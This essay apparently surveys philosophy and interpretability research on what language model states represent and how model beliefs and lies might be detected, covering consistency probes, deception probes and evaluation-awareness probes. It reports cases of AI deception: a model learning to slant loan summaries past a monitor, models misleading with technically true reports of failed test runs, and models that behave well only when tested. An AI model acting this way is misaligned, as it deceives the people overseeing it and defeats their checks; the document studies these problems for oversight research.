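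The distinction between facts and beliefs matters because judges can reward only what seems true to them. If every judge wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would reward "Sydney". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that models have access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort those truths. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, contrasts the model with the frog. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes. Cojocariu argues that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers.

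Shea's theory gives some support to both sides. On this theory, a model's answers would acquire the function of winning the judges' approval, just as a child's clapping acquires the function of making a parent smile. But a designer's intention can also supply a function. A company that hires judges usually wants answers that are true, not just answers the judges believe, and it would regard an error the judges shared as a fault in the training. This intention is a reason to say that the model as a whole has the function of answering truthfully. It is less clear that the intention also gives a function to a particular feature the company has never heard of.

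The argument about beliefs also risks ruling out ordinary human beliefs. A student may learn everything they know about uranium from a textbook and from a teacher who marks their exams and who, like the judges, can reward only what seems true. Yet we would normally say that the student's beliefs are about uranium, not about what the teacher thinks of uranium. One could reply that the student can learn about uranium from words because they have spent years dealing directly with other things, such as rocks and metals. Cojocariu would probably favour this kind of reply, since he holds that a child already has a connection with cats before learning the word "cat". But the dispute would then be about whether a system needs some direct contact with the world before it can learn about the rest of the world from others, rather than about judges.

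Other critics describe the whole arrangement as depending on people. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model doesn't directly represent the world, but a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they use content that people have already connected to the world. Their definition of a sound answer makes this dependence explicit:

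P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the situation of the person asking, including what they already know. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that someone would take from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human writing. The answer is sound if every claim in P_AI(h) is also in P_human(h). An answer that repeated an error shared by all the reliable sources would therefore count as sound. This defines success for outputs, so it doesn't settle what any internal state represents. But it shows how one could assess a model in detail without comparing its answers directly with the world.

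### Which structure does the model exploit?

Williams approaches the question through structural correspondence. Researchers have found many such correspondences between language models and the world. Abdou and colleagues, for example, compared the similarities among language models' representations of colour words with the similarities people see among the colours. The two matched modestly, but more closely than expected by chance.

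Williams warns against concluding that the models represent colours. People's use of colour words reflects how similar the colours look, so a model could match the colours as a side effect of relying entirely on patterns among the words. Following Shea, he argues that a correspondence can determine content only if the system exploits it.

That requires later processing to respond to relations among the model's internal states, and there is some evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a language model adds to its activations when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to name China made it name Beijing instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated than this. The result also doesn't show which correspondence explains the model's success, because "Poland" and "Warsaw"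 are related both as words that often occur together and as a country and its capital.

To separate these, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. The model still answers "Warsaw", which is now wrong if its task is to name the capital but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

We can extend the example to include beliefs. Suppose that everyone later hears the news, but most of the existing text about Poland is older and still says "Warsaw". The internal state behind the model's answer stays the same throughout:

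| What the state represents | While almost nobody has heard | After everyone has heard |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland | Wrong | Wrong |
| What people believe the capital is | Right | Wrong |
| The name that usually follows in existing text | Right | Right |

Williams decides among these by looking at training history. Pretraining rewards a probable next token even if it makes the sentence false, so he takes a purely pretrained model's task to be producing probable text. In fine-tuning, judges reject false answers because they are false, so he thinks a fine-tuned model can have the task of answering truthfully. He agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière here, and the objection about judges' beliefs applies to him too.

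But the task of the whole model doesn't settle what each of its internal states represents. Suppose a pretrained model has to continue a text in which someone bad at geography is about to name a country's capital. The model might first work out the real capital and then adjust its answer to resemble the writer's likely mistake. It would then be using a state about the world to predict text. Williams therefore thinks that even a model trained only on text could represent the world, and that researchers will have to find out case by case whether it does.

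He proposes an experiment using cases where the pattern among words differs from the relation between countries and capitals. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit one of these structures more closely, then adjust them to fit the other, and compare the effects on performance. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pretrained model and more accurate answers for a fine-tuned one. A larger improvement from fitting the real capitals would favour worldly content, while a larger improvement from fitting the pattern among words would favour the view that the model represents only text.

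In 2023, Chen and colleagues used probes for latitude and longitude to find directions in two language models, and then changed the activations for a city. Moving the activations away from the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only a little. This is good evidence that the models use something that corresponds to location. But Williams points out that the team didn't test a rival structure based on patterns among words. They also measured success by whether the answers were true, although both models had only been pretrained.

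The proposed experiment is good for separating facts from text, but it doesn't test for beliefs. For that, researchers would need questions on which most judges share a mistake that the rest of the training doesn't repeat. They would also need to know the facts, what the judges believe and how often the relevant words occur together. They would therefore need a fairly detailed model of the environment, covering both the world and the people through whom the AI system learns about it.

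Ordinary accuracy measurements are less useful for settling the dispute. Researchers have shown that the frequencies of words and phrases in the training data strongly affect what language models do. Critics can cite this as a sign that the models represent only text. But Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that these frequencies contain much information about the world, so a model could rely on them to track facts. Similarly, someone who judges a car's distance by how large it looks relies on a pattern in their eyes but still represents the distance.

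The conference paper argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least when it comes to understanding, without having states directed at it. If so, a language model's skill at answering questions about Paris isn't enough to show that its Paris feature represents the city.

### One answer for every word?

The answer may differ from one feature of a model to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of a word like "and" may consist entirely in how it connects sentences. A model can learn that from text, so a feature for "and" wouldn't need any connection with the world. The argument from inherited reference also works better for some words than others. Rhee reports that Steffen Koch's version covers only names and certain general terms. And fine-tuning can give a feature the function of tracking facts only in subjects where the judges checked for accuracy.

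A feature for Paris might then represent the city itself, while a feature for a village that the judges never asked about would represent only how people write about it. This is plausible, but it makes content attribution more laborious. An analyst would need to know the training history relevant to each feature, and couldn't label every feature as being about the world just by showing that the model represents the world in general.

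Rhee goes further and rejects the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. People show that they are talking about Paris by distinguishing it from other places, accepting corrections and carrying on the conversation sensibly. Rhee calls this combination of abilities, descriptions and associations a referential profile. Training on text could give a model a derivative profile, spread over many features and used differently in different contexts. On this account, asking what the Paris feature represents by itself may be a mistake, because the feature is only one part of what lets the model talk about the city.

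Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may have contents that don't match any human concept. Training might have selected the Paris feature for tracking something that helps with prediction and overlaps with the city, its name and its reputation, but isn't exactly any of them.

### Pictures, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that receiving photographs of Paris isn't enough for a model's states to represent the city, because the model still needs the right training history. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with their captions. Photographs show shapes more directly than words can, but training rewards CLIP only for finding the right match, so it could succeed by relating patterns of pixels to patterns of words. Some other systems attach an image network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the language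 model's states then keep whatever content they already had.

Giving a language model a robot body may not help it represent the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into a series of steps a robot can carry out. But the robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so on this theory they can't change what its states represent.

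The case is different if training depends on what the robot achieves. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and physical actions. Suppose training strengthens a state because it helps a robot grasp a cup. If the cup isn't where the state indicates, the robot will miss it, whatever anyone believes about the cup, so the objection about human judges no longer applies. It could apply again if the robot learned only by copying recordings of human movements, because training would reward resemblance to the recordings instead of success with the cup. Learning to grasp cups also wouldn't by itself give the robot's Paris feature a new function.

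Tools raise the same issue. A model that can search the web receives more recent text, but it is still text that people wrote, and searching after training doesn't change what training selected. Running code is more promising. If training rewards a model for writing programs that work, the reward depends on what happens when those programs run. This could give some of the model's states the function of tracking what a program does.

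Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which part of such a system has the content. It could be the language model, a part that makes plans, or the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools. If Poland did move its capital, an assistant might search the web and correctly answer "Kraków" even though its language model alone would have answered "Warsaw".

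## Can a model's beliefs and lies be identified without knowing the facts?

A language model's answer about the capital of Poland is easy to check. Oversight is harder when nobody can check the answer, for example when a model reports that a million-line program contains no deliberate flaw. The people relying on that report would like to know whether the model believes it.

Burns, Ye and colleagues point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate people may learn to repeat their mistakes, and that one trained to win human approval may learn to make false statements that its judges can't detect. In either case, the model's activations might track the truth better than its answers do.

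It seems possible to detect a lie without knowing the facts. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" to mislead a tourist is lying, on the usual definition, even though the statement is true. The lie depends on a mismatch between what the speaker says and what they believe. An analyst could look for the same mismatch in a model, but would first have to find the model's beliefs in its activations.

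### Searching for truth by consistency

Burns and colleagues tried to identify a model's beliefs using only the logical rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺, which ends with "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations.

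The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe whose output p(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is supposed to be the probability that text x is true. Instead of comparing this output with labels, training minimizes the average over all questions of

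loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. After training, the probe answers "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The rule doesn't determine which end of the scale stands for truth, because a perfect probe remains perfect if we swap true and false. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires knowing some answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could, in principle, show which end stands for truth. This should work because "A and B" is false whenever either part is false, but with the labels swapped it can be labelled true when one part is labelled false.

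Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after adjusting for any preference for one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The team also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to try to make the models imitate the errors. Most models' accuracy hardly fell, but UnifiedQA's dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. This suggests that activations can contain a correct answer that the output doesn't, though the evidence comes from a single model.

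### A proof that any property will do

CCS depends on the assumption that few features other than truth satisfy its consistency rule. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this rule perfectly.

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything, such as mentioning an animal. Now define a probe by

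p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The first term of the loss becomes [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The second becomes min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The average that determines the probe's answer is h(q), so the probe answers "yes" to exactly those questions that have the property.

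Two questions are enough to see this:

| Text | Probe for truth | Probe for "the question mentions an animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? No | 0 | 1 |

In both columns, the numbers for each question add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so both probes have a loss of zero. But the animal probe gives the wrong answer on whether Paris is in France. Swapping true and false would correct that answer but make the probe wrong about whether cats are mammals.

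The proof shows only that these probes exist. Training may not find them, and a weighted sum of real activations may not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS would find when they added distractions to the texts. In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, and the probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many training runs it sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently.

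In a more realistic version, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text, but according to earlier examples, she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answers Alice would have given for new texts about companies, but did well on other topics.

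Even these results don't establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues mention that, in the version where she states it, the direction might track only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text. The experiment shows only that the direction doesn't represent the review's sentiment.

The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original results either. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, and the two methods made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

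Burns argued that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be fairly consistent. Their view seems stronger. Adding logical rules would help to exclude a feature for "Banana", but someone can be wrong about many things without breaking any of those rules.

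### Probes trained on known truths

Researchers can instead train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and their probes did well on subjects left out of training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

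Probes that were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts were only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 53% to 60%, which is still poor for probes trained on the same facts without "not".

They also tried CCS on pairs of simple statements and their negations. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was 50% to 57%. In one layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.99 and those with "not" 0.012. It had evidently learned to detect negation, despite the step that subtracts the averages.

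Better training data could probably correct this particular failure. Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, commonly believed, and accepted by scientists. The labels can't separate these properties, as with dogs and dog-shaped things. If the people who write the labels share a mistake, a probe for what is commonly believed will score higher than a probe for truth. The properties differ mainly on questions that are disputed or that nobody can answer, and those are the questions for which overseers want the probe.

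Consistency doesn't separate them either. Let P be the property of being commonly believed. For any statement x,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

So "true and commonly believed" obeys the same law of probability as "true".

An accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and are very accurate, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Probes are trained to be accurate, so a probe could similarly turn a model's mistakes into correct answers.

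### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They differ in how much an analyst has to know about the world:

| Standard | What it requires | Facts an analyst needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
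| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The correct answers |
| Coherence | The beliefs obey logic and probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence | No answers, but which sentences agree or conflict |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Some correct answers in each subject, unless coherence is the only test |
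| Use | The model relies on the state as a belief when it produces its output | Usually what counts as a good output |

Checking whether a model's beliefs are coherent comes closest to needing no facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. Checking coherence still takes some knowledge of the world, though. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to have the same belief for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Logic alone doesn't make these equivalent, so an analyst has to know how left and right are related.

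Researchers can test whether a model uses its beliefs by changing the activations thought to encode truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers make the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and it switches to recommending the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. But we recognize the new advice as worse only because we know something about umbrellas and newspapers. We also need to know what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest adviser but lead them to say different things.

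The accuracy requirement depends most directly on knowing the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, to allow for models that had learned from misleading texts. They rejected this because it is much harder to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. They start with settled questions, as Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker is mostly right about obvious things. After identifying true beliefs this way, an analyst can look for false ones.

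So an analyst needs facts to calibrate the method but not each time they use it. For this to work, the same decoding has to hold for questions that nobody can answer. There is some evidence against this. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Success in many subjects where the facts are known would make success in an unknown one more likely, but a probe that detects what experts believe could do equally well in the known subjects.

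A model may also have no belief about a question, but the confidence term in CCS still pushes the probe towards a definite answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that existing probes for what models know rest on three flawed assumptions. They propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### Logging a system's thoughts

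Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which is to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He calls this programme propositional interpretability. He explains that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If a system's states for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A system that represents members of some group being refused loans might believe that this happens, or have it as a goal.

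His central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system that records these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The logger would receive a full description of the system's algorithm and current state, "perhaps along with relevant environmental facts".

No existing method comes close to identifying a model's beliefs and lies without knowing the facts. Probes test one proposition at a time and need labels. These are easy to supply for the squares of an Othello board but hard for most real situations, and it isn't obvious what the labels for a goal would be. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before answering, but this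 chain of thought often misdescribes why a model gave its answer.

Chalmers assumes that, with a theory of content, we could at least partly work out a system's attitudes from its computational state and surroundings. He accepts that no complete theory exists. When the surroundings are unknown, he suggests describing the system's beliefs in more neutral terms, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

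Describing what a system represents in neutral terms is a promising way to detect lies with less knowledge of its environment. Suppose a system says that a tank contains no water while it represents the tank as full of clear liquid of the kind found around it. It is lying whether that liquid is H₂O or the XYZ of Twin Earth, so the analyst doesn't need to know which planet it is on. However, the analyst still has to establish that the system's internal state is about a liquid in a tank, rather than about what people would write about one.

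### Labelling a lie

Deception probes, such as those that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested in 2025, are meant to detect deception without reading every belief. Researchers train them to separate a model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. The difficulty is deciding which answers are deceptive.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, a researcher must already have decided what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer.

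Misleading behaviour isn't always strategic. A stick insect misleads predators by looking like a stick. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to playing in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart by changing the situation. For example, if the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

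The same uncertainty arises with a model that Farquhar and others trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't penalize. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of criticizing some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that someone would have to investigate.

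Role-play also raises doubt about whether a model is deceiving anyone. Because ordinary assistants seldom deceive without encouragement, researchers often put them in fictional situations. In one test, researchers tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. If the model then conceals the facility, it may be trying to deceive someone or following an instruction to play a part. Smith and colleagues think this doubt applies to the evaluations by Goldowsky-Dill's team.

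A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose a model answers a question one way in an ordinary conversation and another way after a long fictional introduction. If the introduction changed its belief, both answers were honest.

Liars' Bench is a collection of model replies labelled as honest or as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to test how much information an auditor needs, and explains that a reply is labelled a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. The rule is sensible for settled facts, but it requires the correct answers, so it can't label a lie about something nobody knows. It also assumes that the instruction to deceive changed only what the model said.

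Labelling is easier if we look only for statements that the model takes to be false and ignore what it intends. But *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive by saying things that are misleading but not false. Suppose a model runs a test ten times, the test fails the first nine times, and the model reports that "the last run finished without errors". A probe that detects only statements the model takes to be false would miss this, because the model believes its report is true.

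### Lie detectors in new settings

Smith and colleagues also consider training models to deceive, so that researchers know more about what the models are hiding. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 such "model organisms", models that researchers give a fault in order to study it. All 13 reason in writing before they answer. Cooney used this reasoning to check their hidden beliefs, and showed that the beliefs carried over to tasks left out of training.

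Cooney tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, one detector that used the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, where prompts gave the models various motives for lying, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the model organisms, only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The other three did much worse than before.

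Cooney acknowledges that the judge had an advantage because the checking process favoured beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The drop may have occurred because the probes had partly learned to detect prompts that encourage lying. Such prompts would have accompanied lying in the prompted tests, but not in models that had learned to lie through training.

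One can also ask a model whether its own statement was true. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that this worked fairly well even for lies they had trained models to tell. The average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when the judge was a model with extra training in honesty. But the researchers had not trained the lying models to defend their lies when used as lie detectors. A model that lied more consistently could presumably also lie when asked whether its statement was true.

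These experiments all rely on situations where researchers know, or think they know, what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* addresses part of the problem by testing each probe on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. This can reveal that a probe has learned to detect only one kind of lie, but it can't show that the probe will recognize a lie in a situation unlike any that researchers know how to label.

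### Being tested, or reading unnatural text?

A model that behaved well only during tests would need some way to tell that it was being tested. Researchers might therefore look for an "evaluation awareness" direction by training a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. But test prompts are often unnatural, and may describe an implausible emergency or supply exactly the information needed to do something wrong. The direction the probe finds could therefore represent being tested, or only that the text is odd.

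To distinguish these, researchers would need prompts in which the two properties come apart:

| Prompt | If the direction represents being tested | If it represents unnatural text |
|---|---|---|
| An implausible scenario from a safety test | Active | Active |
| An ordinary request from a user | Inactive | Inactive |
| A naturally written message that mentions that this is a test | Active | Inactive |
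| A garbled file that a user wants to repair | Inactive | Active |

A probe trained only on prompts like those in the first two rows could have learned either property. The other two rows help distinguish the two, but they don't rule out every other explanation. The direction might respond to the word "test", for instance, so the researchers would also need messages that mention school tests or blood tests.

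Steering alone wouldn't settle which property the direction represents. Suppressing the direction might make a model behave worse in safety tests whichever property it is, because the model may normally infer from the oddness of the text that it is being tested.

The labels can also be a problem when researchers know the facts. Researchers know which prompts are tests because they wrote them, whereas they lack the facts when a model makes a claim nobody can check. But they want the probe to detect whether the model believes it is being tested. If they copy a real user's request word for word into a test, the model receives the same input and has the same activations in both cases, so its belief stays the same while the label changes from "real" to "test". To train a probe for that belief, they would have to label each prompt by whether the model takes it to be a test.
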